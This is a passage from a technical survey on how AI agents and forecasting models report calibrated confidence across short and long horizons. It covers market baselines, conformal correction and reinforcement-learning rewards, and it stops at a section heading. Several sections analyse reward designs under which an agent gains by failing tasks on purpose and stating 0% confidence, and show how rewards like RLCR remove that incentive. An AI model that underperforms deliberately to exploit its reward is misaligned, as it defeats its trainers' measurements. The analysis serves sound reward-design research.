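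A model's skill score can fall even as its forecasts improve, because the score measures them against the market's. If the model's Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.09 while the market's improves from 0.20 to 0.05, the model's skill score drops from +0.15 to −0.80. Near the close, most of the uncertainty has gone, and a little unnecessary doubt can multiply a forecast's error. If the event happens, a forecast of 85% has a squared error of 0.0225, which is 25 times the 0.0009 for a forecast of 97%.

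Such doubt may explain much of the late decline. In Prophet Arena, the models were often less certain than the market about events that later happened. In TimeSeek, all ten models did far worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90%, but seven beat it when the price was between 40% and 60%. Models may therefore be underconfident when an answer is nearly settled, even though their numerical ranges in QuantSightBench were too narrow.

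Web search helped most near the close. It raised the skill score by an average of 0.06 at the 1% mark and 1.18 at the 99% mark. Part of this difference arises because the score is divided by the market's error, which is much smaller late on, but late news is also more likely to contain the answer.

As with tasks of different lengths, comparing Brier scores across forecasting horizons can be misleading without a baseline such as a market price. *ForecastBench* (2024) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

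| Days ahead | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Brier score | Superforecasters, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.163 | 0.121 |
| 90 | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| 180 | 0.110 | 0.082 |

Both did best at 180 days. Half a year is unlikely to be easier to predict than a month, so the mix of questions probably made the longest forecasts look good.

Market prices can understate the probability of distant events because traders must wait to be paid. At 5% interest, a trader shouldn't pay more than about 95 cents today for a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) found experimentally that extending the wait from four days to two years raised the average price error by 0.72 percentage points, and that paying interest removed most of this increase. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) found that real prices had a Brier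 score of 0.03 within 30 days of settlement and 0.11 beyond 180 days, but adjusting for the delay improved the scores only modestly. Even a five-point bias adds only 0.0025 to an expected Brier score, so slow payment is unlikely to account for much of the models' early lead.

When questions have deadlines, the date of the check also affects how accurate the forecasts look. Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening within a year, at a constant rate. After six months, about 29 will have happened, and none of the other questions can resolve as no until the year is over. Anyone who checked only the resolved questions would see that all of them resolved as yes and wrongly conclude that 50% was far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated perfect forecaster.

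### Predictions that become inputs

Instead of asking a language model for a range, an agent can use a time-series foundation model, which is trained on many number sequences and can extend a new one without further training. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five of these models on six datasets. For each level a model predicted, they compared the share of outcomes that fell below it with the share the model had forecast. Over forecasts up to 64 steps long, the average gap between the two shares was near or below 5 percentage points on most of the data, and the models were not consistently over- or underconfident. The gap grew somewhat as the forecasts reached further ahead.

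The main exception was monthly counts of US patents, where the gap was between 15 and 26 points. The models did very well on hourly product reviews, but 64 steps cover less than three days of those reviews and more than five years of patents. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead a model is forecasting.

Some of these models can predict only a limited number of steps at once, so to go further they add their predictions to the data and predict again. The simplest method feeds back only the median or mean of each forecast, which discards the uncertainty. Suppose a model correctly predicts a random walk 64 steps at a time, with σ = 1. Its 90% range at step 64 is ±13.2. The model then treats its median forecast as an observation, so at step 65 the range shrinks to ±1.6, when it should be ±13.3. By step 256 the range is back to ±13.2, which is half the correct width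 and contains the outcome only 59% of the time. If the model predicts 16 steps at a time, that figure falls to 32%.

Adler and colleagues tested two ways of carrying uncertainty forward over 256 steps:

- Branching continues from nine versions of the future, one for each predicted level from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Each version produces nine new levels, and the method reduces the resulting 81 values to nine again.
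- The trajectory method simulates 100 separate futures. Each time, it feeds back values drawn at random from the predicted distribution, then reads the final range from the spread of the 100 results.

The models that fed their predictions back in as inputs were still overconfident when forecasting far ahead, but the trajectory method was generally better calibrated than branching. When branching used blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes that fell within the predicted ranges was often more than 15 percentage points too low. Longer blocks reduced this shortfall.

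Branching may do worse because it leaves out the extremes. Nine values at the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile of a bell curve have only about 60% of its variance, so the method would lose some of the spread each time it fed them back, and shorter blocks mean it feeds them back more often. TiRex and YingLong, two models that can predict far ahead without using their own forecasts as inputs, tended to be better calibrated and were not significantly over- or underconfident.

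### Plans built from simulated steps

An agent can make the same mistake when it plans. Some agents use a world model, a learned program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. To test a 20-step plan, the agent feeds each predicted state into the next prediction. If it simulates the plan once, sees it succeed and reports 95% confidence, it has treated 19 predicted states as if they were observations.

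How fast the error grows depends on what each step does to earlier errors. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1% and multiplies the existing error by L. After h steps, the total error can reach 1% × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

| L | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 16% | over 1,000% |

A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has L below 1, since it ends up in the same place wherever it starts. Billiards has L above 1, because each collision magnifies a small error in the angle.

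*SmallWorlds* (2025) measured error growth for several world models in simple simulated settings. MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before, had relatively low error over short stretches, but its error then grew exponentially. Error grew less in three other models, perhaps because their predictions gradually came to depend less on the starting state and more on general patterns in how the setting behaves. On a task with a spinning object, the error decreased, probably because the object came to rest.

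Models that predict images also drift. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) gave eight world models and video generators the same sequences of nine actions. Every model became less consistent as the sequence grew, and most scored below 75% after the fifth or sixth action. PAN, a model trained to keep neighbouring frames consistent, declined most slowly. *PAN* (2025), by the model's developers, adds that good single steps do not guarantee a stable long simulation. Two systems with the same underlying video generator behaved in opposite ways over long sequences. An agent therefore can't judge a world model's long simulations from its accuracy on the next step.

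Language models can simulate text-based settings more reliably when the rules are fixed. *From Word to World* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 to predict how a setting would respond to an agent's actions, then checked whether plans that worked in the simulation also worked in the real setting. The consistency scores were 96% in ALFWorld, 91% in SciWorld and 92% in TextWorld, three text simulators. In a more open-ended setting with search results, the score for a GPT-4o agent was 56%. It rose to nearly 100% when the simulation began with real search results, so most of the inconsistency came from guessing what a search would return.

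The usual remedy is to keep simulations short. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a bound on the gap between simulated and real rewards that grows in proportion to both the length of the simulation and the error per step. Simulating five steps from each of many observed states therefore does less harm than simulating 500 steps from one. Another remedy is to train several world models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) used 100 models because five were too few for long simulations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that the known remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

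These measurements show how accurate the simulations are, not how much confidence agents report in their plans. The time-series results suggest that an agent should simulate many futures, with random draws at each step, and use the share that succeed as its confidence. This method accounts for chance but not for errors in the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that moving the billing database never loses a record, all 100 simulated futures will succeed.

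### Correcting each horizon separately

An agent whose ranges are too narrow can use conformal prediction to correct them from its past errors, even if it doesn't know why the ranges are wrong. To make a 90% range, the simplest form of the method finds the size that 90% of past errors stayed below and extends the range that far on either side of the forecast. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, but future errors must resemble past ones.

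If a forecast range has the same width at every distance, it will be too wide for near forecasts or too narrow for distant ones. Suppose half the forecasts are one step ahead, with a standard deviation of 1, and half are 16 steps ahead, with a standard deviation of 4. A range of ±5.1 would contain 90% of all outcomes, but it would contain virtually every outcome one step ahead and only 80% of those 16 steps ahead.

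Lade, J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, keep a separate record for each horizon, which in their experiments was 1, 5, 12 or 24 steps. Each record holds the last 200 errors at that distance, a running estimate of the forecaster's bias, and an allowance α_t, which is the share of misses the method currently aims for. When an outcome arrives, the method:

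1. adds the new error to the record for that horizon and drops the oldest;
2. updates the allowance to α_t + γ(0.10 − m), where m is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't;
3. sets the next range wide enough to contain all but a share α_t of the recorded errors, using the new allowance.

The update rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, an earlier method. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.0045, which widens the range, and a hit raises the allowance by 0.0005. The changes balance when one range in ten misses.

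Over T forecasts, the allowance changes by a total of γ × (0.10T − number of misses). If it starts at 0.10 and stays between 0 and 1, the miss rate is therefore guaranteed to be within 0.9/(γT) of 10%. With γ = 0.005, the miss rate must be within 18 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 forecasts and within one point after 18,000. In practice the method got that close much sooner, and average coverage in the simulated tests was between 89.8% and 90.0%.

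The guarantee applies to the long-run average at each horizon, not to any single forecast. A method could satisfy it with ranges that are too wide in quiet months and too narrow in a crisis.

If a forecaster is always too low, widening its range on both sides makes the range wider than necessary. In one example, a jump in the data left a model's forecasts about 4 units too low. The ordinary adaptive method reached 90% coverage with ranges 8.7 units wide. Lade and colleagues' version also shifted the centre of the range by the estimated bias, and needed ranges only 5.5 units wide. On simulated data with such jumps, this correction gave 13% to 17% better results on a score that penalises both width and misses. On three real datasets, scores were 6% to 15% worse, so the correction is worth using only when a forecaster has a lasting bias.

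Correcting forecast ranges by horizon works well when outcomes arrive quickly. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) reached the intended coverage for forecasts one to 15 days ahead. For solar power, *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) kept coverage between 95.5% and 95.8% at every horizon. At the longest horizon, its ranges were wider than those of competing methods, whose ranges were too narrow and missed too many outcomes.

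Slow outcomes make adaptation much harder. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) compared conformal methods on 48 economic series, and all of them lost coverage as the horizon grew. The method that did best one step ahead got worse fastest. At 12 steps, two methods that don't adapt did best, because feedback arrived too late for the others to use. An agent that makes monthly forecasts a year ahead would need almost 17 years to collect 200 errors. Consecutive forecasts would also cover 11 of the same months, so their errors would contain far less information than 200 independent ones.

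Agents' forecasts of their own working time are easier to correct, because most outcomes arrive within hours. An agent could record the ratio of actual to forecast time for each run and use those ratios to add an upper limit to its forecasts, whereas Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents gave only a single figure. If 95% of past runs took less than six times the forecast, a 15-minute forecast would have a 95% upper limit of 90 minutes. The agent would need separate records for short and long tasks, and the record for two-day projects would fill slowly.

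## Training agents to report confidence that fits the horizon

Training can change the confidence an agent reports, instead of correcting it afterward from a record of past errors. Changing how the agent is asked has much less effect. *Last Step Matters* also tried asking for confidence after the agent's reasoning and in a separate call, but the answers still predicted little until near the end of a run.

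The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Most of these programs reward only correct results, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. An agent will learn to report its confidence honestly only if the reward depends on the percentages it reports, but a badly designed reward can teach it to fail on purpose.

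### A reward for success and honesty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and a confidence q. The reward is

Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 100% confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at 0% earns 0, and a wrong answer at 100% earns −1.

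If the chance of success is p, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected penalty is then p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p and is zero for an answer that is sure to be wrong, so the model never gains by failing on purpose.

A Brier penalty alone doesn't have this property. It is zero when the model reports 0% confidence and fails, just as when it reports 100% confidence and succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of success could therefore raise its expected reward from −0.25 to 0 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, creates a similar incentive even when combined with a reward of 1 for success. The table shows the average reward for honest reporting.

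| Chance of success | RLCR | Brier penalty alone | Success plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, a model with less than about a 65% chance of success would earn more by failing on purpose. The logarithmic penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for success can always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule with bounded penalties removes this incentive if the reward for success is large enough.

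The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. Ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the model's ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts only lowered its HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

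*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) argues that scoring each confidence separately pushes it towards 0 or 1, which leaves too little information to rank answers. In theory these pushes balance at p, the probability that the answer is right, so the objection is about what happens in practice. The paper's method, CARE, pools answers to different questions and finds the confidence thresholds that keep errors among accepted answers within set limits. It rewards the model for placing correct answers above each threshold and wrong ones below it. On mathematics problems, CARE raised the share of questions the model could answer with at most 5% errors from 0.8% under RLCR to 42.4%. However, with a fixed threshold, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. CARE's confidences are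 therefore better for ranking answers than for use as probabilities.

### How long tasks can upset the balance

RLCR and CARE score one confidence per answer, so neither shows how to train an agent that works for many steps. The p² reward for honest reporting also depends on the reward for success. If success is rewarded with 0.5 instead of 1, honest reporting yields p(p − 0.5), and an agent with less than a 50% chance of success does better by failing on purpose. Chances of success are lowest on long tasks, so a poor choice of weights would do the most damage there.

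Scoring confidence at every step can create the same incentive. Suppose an agent's reward is 1 for success, minus the sum of the squared errors in its stated confidence over 50 steps. If its chance of success stays at 90% until the end and it reports 90% at each step, its expected reward is 0.9 − 50 × 0.09, or −3.6. It could get about zero by deliberately failing at the first step and reporting 0% from then on. Over T steps, deliberate failure gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 1 − 1/T. Averaging the penalty over the steps instead of summing it removes this incentive.

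### Scoring each step against the final outcome

For long tasks, the confidence stated at each step should also be scored on the right event. If training scored it on whether that step was correct, an agent whose steps are right 99% of the time would learn to say 99% throughout a 200-step task that it will probably fail. Hathidara instead scores every step's confidence against the final outcome. In live training, each round works as follows:

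1. The program picks four tasks, and the agent attempts each one six times. At every step, the agent chooses an action and states its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the attempt will eventually succeed.
2. When an attempt ends, every step in it gets the same label Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Each step earns a reward r, which is mainly 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence. The step earns another 0.2 if the agent wrote its confidence in the required format, and some versions add a small term that affects how far confidence spreads out.
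4. The program compares each step with the averages for the six attempts at that task. The step's credit is (Y − average Y) + (r − average r).
5. Training makes actions and confidence statements with positive credit more likely, and those with negative credit less likely.

Suppose two of the six attempts succeed and the average step reward is 0.75. Ignoring the extra terms, a step with 80% confidence gets a credit of 0.88 in a successful attempt and −0.72 in a failed one. At 20% confidence, a step in a failed attempt gets only −0.12, because the low confidence partly offsets the failure. Each step's credit combines the outcome with only that step's calibration reward, so calibration rewards don't accumulate over a long run to outweigh success.

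If all six attempts fail, the first part of the credit is zero for every step. But steps with lower confidence still get above-average credit, so the agent learns to state low confidence on that task from the first step.

Offline training uses recorded runs by the untrained agent, one per game. The model reads the history up to a given step and writes eight possible continuations, each with an action and a confidence. Training rewards each continuation for matching the recorded action and for a confidence close to the recorded outcome. This takes fewer resources than live training, but the model never acts on its own choices, so it learns to predict whether the untrained agent will succeed.

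### Results from recorded runs

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately for three simulated environments: ALFWorld, TextWorld's text adventures, and WebShop. The table shows how well the model's confidence predicted the final outcome, measured by AUROC.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
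| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In two of the three environments, a formula that used only step number and output length predicted the outcome better than the trained confidence did. The training still added information, because after Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that those two numbers could explain, the remainder predicted the outcome with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training. The WebShop results are imprecise because the test runs contained only about 20 steps from successful attempts.

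Six forms of calibration reward gave similar AUROCs on WebShop, between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them was absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so the choice of scoring rule may still matter for calibration.

Training also made the unpredictability of the model's wording a less reliable sign of failure. Before training, it was a better guide to failure than the model's stated confidence in all three environments. After training, it did worse than chance on TextWorld and WebShop.

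### Results from live runs

In the live experiments, the same model played ALFWorld with a limit of 30 steps, and Hathidara tested it on 128 new tasks. The control version of the training rewarded only the answer format. Four other versions also rewarded calibration, with an extra term that either pulled confidence towards 50% or rewarded distance from the group's average. The "balanced" versions gave successes and failures equal weight.

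| Training | Task success | Mean confidence | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 48% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Format only | 19% | 47% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Brier, pulled towards 50% | 19% | 16% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Same, balanced | 20% | 16% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Brier, pushed away from average | 19% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
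| Same, balanced | 20% | 8% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

Calibration training did not reduce task success, and it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of that improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Although 20% of the untrained agent's attempts succeeded, only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, because its failed attempts were about four times as long. If the trained agents had always stated the average share of steps that belong to successful attempts, their Brier scores would have been between 0.044 and 0.054, and their actual scores fell in the same range.

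The low ECE over all steps can also hide errors at the start. The last two versions had the lowest ECE overall, but in the first three steps their confidence averaged about 10% when the success rate was about 20%. These steps are a small share of the total, so they hardly affect the overall ECE. A user deciding whether to let a run continue would do better with the versions whose confidence was pulled towards 50%, because their early confidence was close to the success rate.

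That pull makes stated confidence less accurate later in the run. With the weights Hathidara used, an agent whose real chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4. This means stating 14% when failure is certain and 86% when success is certain. If the average chance of success is 5.7%, the agent's average confidence should be about 18%, close to the 16% that the trained agents stated. Most of their remaining calibration error may therefore come from the reward. On very long tasks, where the real chance of success may be 1%, an agent trained with this reward would learn to say 15%.

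### Telling tasks apart and telling attempts apart

The early AUROC rose with calibration training, but a pooled figure can reflect a task's difficulty or a step's place in the run as well as how the attempt is going. To separate these explanations, Hathidara calculated AUROC in four ways:

- The pooled comparison sets any step from a successful attempt against any step from a failed one, so all three explanations can contribute.
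- The between-task comparison replaces each step's confidence with the average for its task, leaving only differences between tasks.
- The within-task comparison sets successful attempts against failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty.
- The depth-matched comparison also requires the two steps to have the same step number, so only differences between the attempts remain.

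| Comparison | Untrained | Range after calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Depth-matched, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

In ALFWorld, training made the agent somewhat better at telling which tasks it would complete, but not which attempts at the same task would succeed. The improvement across tasks was statistically clear for only one of the four versions. The figures for attempts at the same task are imprecise because only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. Each version was trained only once, so another run could give different results.

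The clearest change came at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. In a test on 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at this step every time when set to give its most likely answer. After training, the pooled AUROC at the first step was between 0.64 and 0.70, so the agent had learned to recognise some of the tasks it would fail from their descriptions and starting positions. Task length may have been one of the clues, but Hathidara does not report confidence by task length.

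After training, the success rate among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But training would not have helped a user who picked the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, because that half succeeded about 36% of the time with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones.

Live training in TextWorld gave a more hopeful result, but the agent still could not tell its promising attempts from the others in the first three steps. Within-task AUROC for those steps rose by 0.07 on the tasks that had mixed results both before and after training. Over all mixed tasks, however, it was only 0.51 after training, compared with 0.52 for the agent trained only on format. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that separately trained monitors did little better at this point in a run, so the first few steps may contain too little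 evidence.

### Running confidence as a value function

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected future reward from any point in a run. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, this value is the probability of eventual success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this probability is also the running confidence with the best expected Brier score at each step. Methods for learning value functions can therefore also train running confidence.

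One such method, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate towards the estimate at the next step. Only the last estimate moves towards the actual outcome. Calibrated confidence does not drift predictably, and this method trains the estimates to have that property.

Suppose 100 runs on the billing system reach the point where the code compiles, and half of them go on to succeed. Only two of the 100 rewrote the database first, and both failed. Training on final outcomes would give the rewrite a 0% chance of success, based on those two runs. Temporal-difference learning would give it about 50%, based on all 100. The 50% estimate is better if the two runs were just unlucky, but it's too high if the rewrite left a flaw that the agent can't see once the code compiles.

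Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested this on models that control robots, training a separate predictor to estimate the chance of success during each attempt. In every setting they tested, predictors trained with temporal differences had better Brier scores than predictors trained directly on the final outcome. When one predictor also chose among actions proposed by a robot model called OpenVLA, the success rate rose by 15%. They have not tested the method on language-model agents with hundreds of steps, where it should help most because long runs provide few final outcomes to learn from.

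A value function describes a particular agent, so if training makes the agent better at its tasks, its old confidence becomes too low. Live training corrects for this with new outcomes, but offline training keeps using outcomes from the old agent.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution. For agents, *AgentPRM* (2025) defines this score as the probability of eventual success after a given action, and trains the model to match estimates of that probability using squared error. One way to estimate it is to continue the task several times from the same point, as Shen and colleagues did with failed coding runs. If three of eight continuations succeed, the training label is 0.375, which is more informative than a single success or failure.

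The computation needed for such labels grows with the square of the run's length. Eight continuations from every step of a 20-step run take about 1,500 steps, if each continued run ends up as long as the original. For a 200-step run, they take about 160,000. Researchers could label only some steps, or use temporal differences instead.

Process reward models can improve an agent even if their scores are poor estimates of its chance of success. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that small models trained with a process reward model beat agents built on GPT-4o in ALFWorld. But *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models for mathematics consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially on harder problems and when weaker models wrote the solutions. The scores were not adjusted for the model that would finish the work. Recalibration removed most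 of this bias.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports similar overconfidence. Its correction gives a range for the chance of success instead of a single number. This improved calibration substantially when the original scores ranked solutions well. An agent that used an uncorrected process reward model for its running confidence would probably be most overconfident on the tasks it found hardest.

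### Confidence about the world

An agent can also learn to report what it is unsure about. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two models and trains them together. A belief model keeps a list of claims about the world, such as where a key is, and rates each on a seven-level scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". A policy model chooses each action from this list, the goal and the latest observation. It does not read the full history, so its input stays about the same length as the run gets longer.

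The policy model earns a reward only for completing the task. The belief model's reward is the average of four parts, and badly formatted output earns nothing:

- including new information and dropping outdated claims;
- making claims that match the true state of the game, with half credit if a claim is true but its certainty label is wrong;
- using all seven labels evenly;
- eventual success, which counts for less at later steps.

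Rewarding an even spread of labels can conflict with honesty. Late in a game, when the agent has checked nearly everything, most of its claims should be labeled "confirmed", but a mixture of labels would earn more on this part of the reward.

With Qwen3-4B, *Agent-BRACE* completed 79% of games across three kinds of TextWorld game, compared with 74% for the same model trained to choose actions directly. Reducing the seven labels to two lowered the completion rate to 65%, so the finer distinctions seem to help the agent act.

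The labels did worse as probabilities. Their Brier score improved from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 by step 14, but answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. This is partly because Singh and colleagues scored "unknown" as a probability of about zero, although early in a game 68% of the claims with that label were true. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time.

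These labels do not predict whether the agent will succeed, because it may know exactly where the key is and still have too few steps left to reach the door. A list of doubtful claims could help the agent estimate its chances, but Singh and colleagues did not train it to make that estimate.

### Learning from real events

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to forecast real events. Every evening, the system selects 500 yes/no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The agent searches the web and gives a probability for each. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model.

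The reward is a Brier penalty alone. This is safe here because the agent can't influence the weather in Dallas to make its forecasts correct. The same reward would be unsafe for forecasts of events the agent could influence, such as its own success on a task.

Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They tested all the daily versions on a single day with the same 500 questions, so later versions had no advantage from fresher news. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved as training went on.

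Since every training question was due to resolve the next day, the results don't show whether the agents learned to be less certain about more distant events. The system discarded the roughly 36% of questions that had no available outcome at the scheduled time. With longer deadlines, discarding unresolved questions could teach the agents to overestimate how often events happen, because a question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens but can resolve no only at the deadline.

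Waiting a year for a reward is also impractical because the agent will have changed by then, so researchers can train on old questions instead. Han and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a model on more than 110,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. That model was given information collected in advance, so it did not learn to search. Old questions could cover every horizon from a day to a year, as long as the agent saw only information available at the time of the forecast.

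### A proposed recipe for different task lengths

No known study has trained an agent's running confidence on tasks of widely different lengths and then tested it on longer ones. The proposed recipe below extends Hathidara's method with varied task lengths, stated step budgets, balanced weight across lengths, and a test on tasks longer than any in training.

Training on tasks of varied lengths gives the agent a reason to consider length when it reports confidence. Suppose it completes 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and sees equal numbers of each. Always reporting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while reporting the right figure for each length improves it to 0.16. If the success rates were 55% and 45%, reporting the right figures would improve the score by only 0.0025, and the agent might never learn to distinguish the two lengths.

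An agent that knows its step budget can work out how many steps it has left. Hathidara's prompt did not include the 30-step limit, so an agent at step 28 had no direct way to know that it was about to run out. Barkan and colleagues told their agents how many tool calls they had used, but did not train them. In training, the same task could appear with budgets of 20, 50 and 200 steps. A run that succeeds at step 35 could provide a failure label for the 20-step budget and a success label for the other two, if the agent would have acted the same way under each.

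Without an adjustment, a 200-step run contributes 20 times as many scored steps as a 10-step run, so the longest runs dominate the training. Weighting the steps can correct this, but the weights should depend only on what is known when the agent states its confidence, such as the step budget or the task's expected length. Dividing each step's weight by the final length of its run would teach the agent the wrong probabilities. Suppose 20% of runs succeed, successful runs take 7 steps and failed ones take 30. An agent at step 5 that can't tell the two kinds apart should state 20%, but with these weights it would score best by stating 52%, because each step of a shorter, successful run counts for more.

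Hathidara's balanced versions have a similar flaw because they weight steps by outcome. In a group with two successes in six attempts, the balanced Brier reward on its own is highest at a confidence of 50%, not at the actual success rate of 33%.

Balanced weights can't make up for a shortage of long runs. In 10,000 steps, researchers could run 1,000 tasks of 10 steps or 50 tasks of 200 steps. If the success rate is near 50%, their estimate of it would typically be within 1.6 percentage points for the short tasks and within 7 for the long ones. Temporal-difference learning might reduce this problem by using what different runs have in common.

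Researchers should save the longest tasks for testing, because users will want to delegate projects longer than any with known outcomes. Singh and colleagues did something close to this for task success. They trained *Agent-BRACE* on small games with at most 15 steps, and it still did well on larger ones with up to 100. They did not test whether its confidence in finishing fell by the right amount on the larger games. Researchers could train running confidence on runs of up to 30 steps, then compare it with actual success rates on runs of 100 and 200 steps. Hathidara's live ALFWorld experiment took about eight hours on one graphics processor, so a small version of this test would take little computing time.

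## Checking whether the confidence can be trusted at every length

Researchers who test a trained agent on longer runs need to know at which lengths its confidence is inaccurate. A single calibration figure can't show this, because errors at different points in a run can cancel out.

### How one figure can hide a drift

Lin and colleagues gave 300 HotpotQA questions to an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B. The agent could search or answer, had at most six steps, and at every step stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. Over all 954 estimates, the calibration error was 0.125. The table splits the estimates by step, with gaps calculated before rounding.

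| Step | Runs reaching it | Stated confidence | Actual success | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 points | −7 points |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

The agent began underconfident and ended badly overconfident. Two-thirds of the runs finished at step 3, and 77% of those succeeded, so the runs that continued were mostly going badly. The agent lowered its confidence after step 3, but its success rate fell faster. Only 15 runs reached step 6, but across steps 4 to 6 its confidence exceeded its success rate by 29 points (95% interval 14 to 42).

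The researchers then recalibrated the estimates with a single curve, fitted to all the steps together, that mapped stated confidence to observed success. The calibration error fell to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but the estimates at steps 5 and 6 became more overconfident. About 90% of the estimates came from the first three steps, where a run with middling confidence usually succeeded. The curve therefore raised middling estimates at every step, including step 6, where the average estimate rose from 45% to 55%.

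The problem persisted in a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 72% of the same questions correctly but was overconfident at every step. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 25 points early in the run and by 61 points late, though the late figure rests on only 13 estimates. Its overall calibration error was 0.248, twice that of the weaker model.

Confidence drifted the same way in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, which lasted up to 50 steps.

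| Model | Runs | Success rate | Gap, steps 1–10 | Gap, steps 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 416 | 32% | +30 | +83 |

In all four tests, models were overconfident late in the run, but early on some were overconfident and others underconfident. Subtracting a standard amount from every agent's confidence therefore can't fix the drift.

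The ALFWorld runs suggest one reason for the late overconfidence. After their first mistake, the models recovered in about 60% of cases, meaning they got back to needing no more actions than before the mistake. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because the repairs used up steps needed later. An agent that sees it has recovered but doesn't count its remaining steps will be too confident.

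### The checkpoint calibration error

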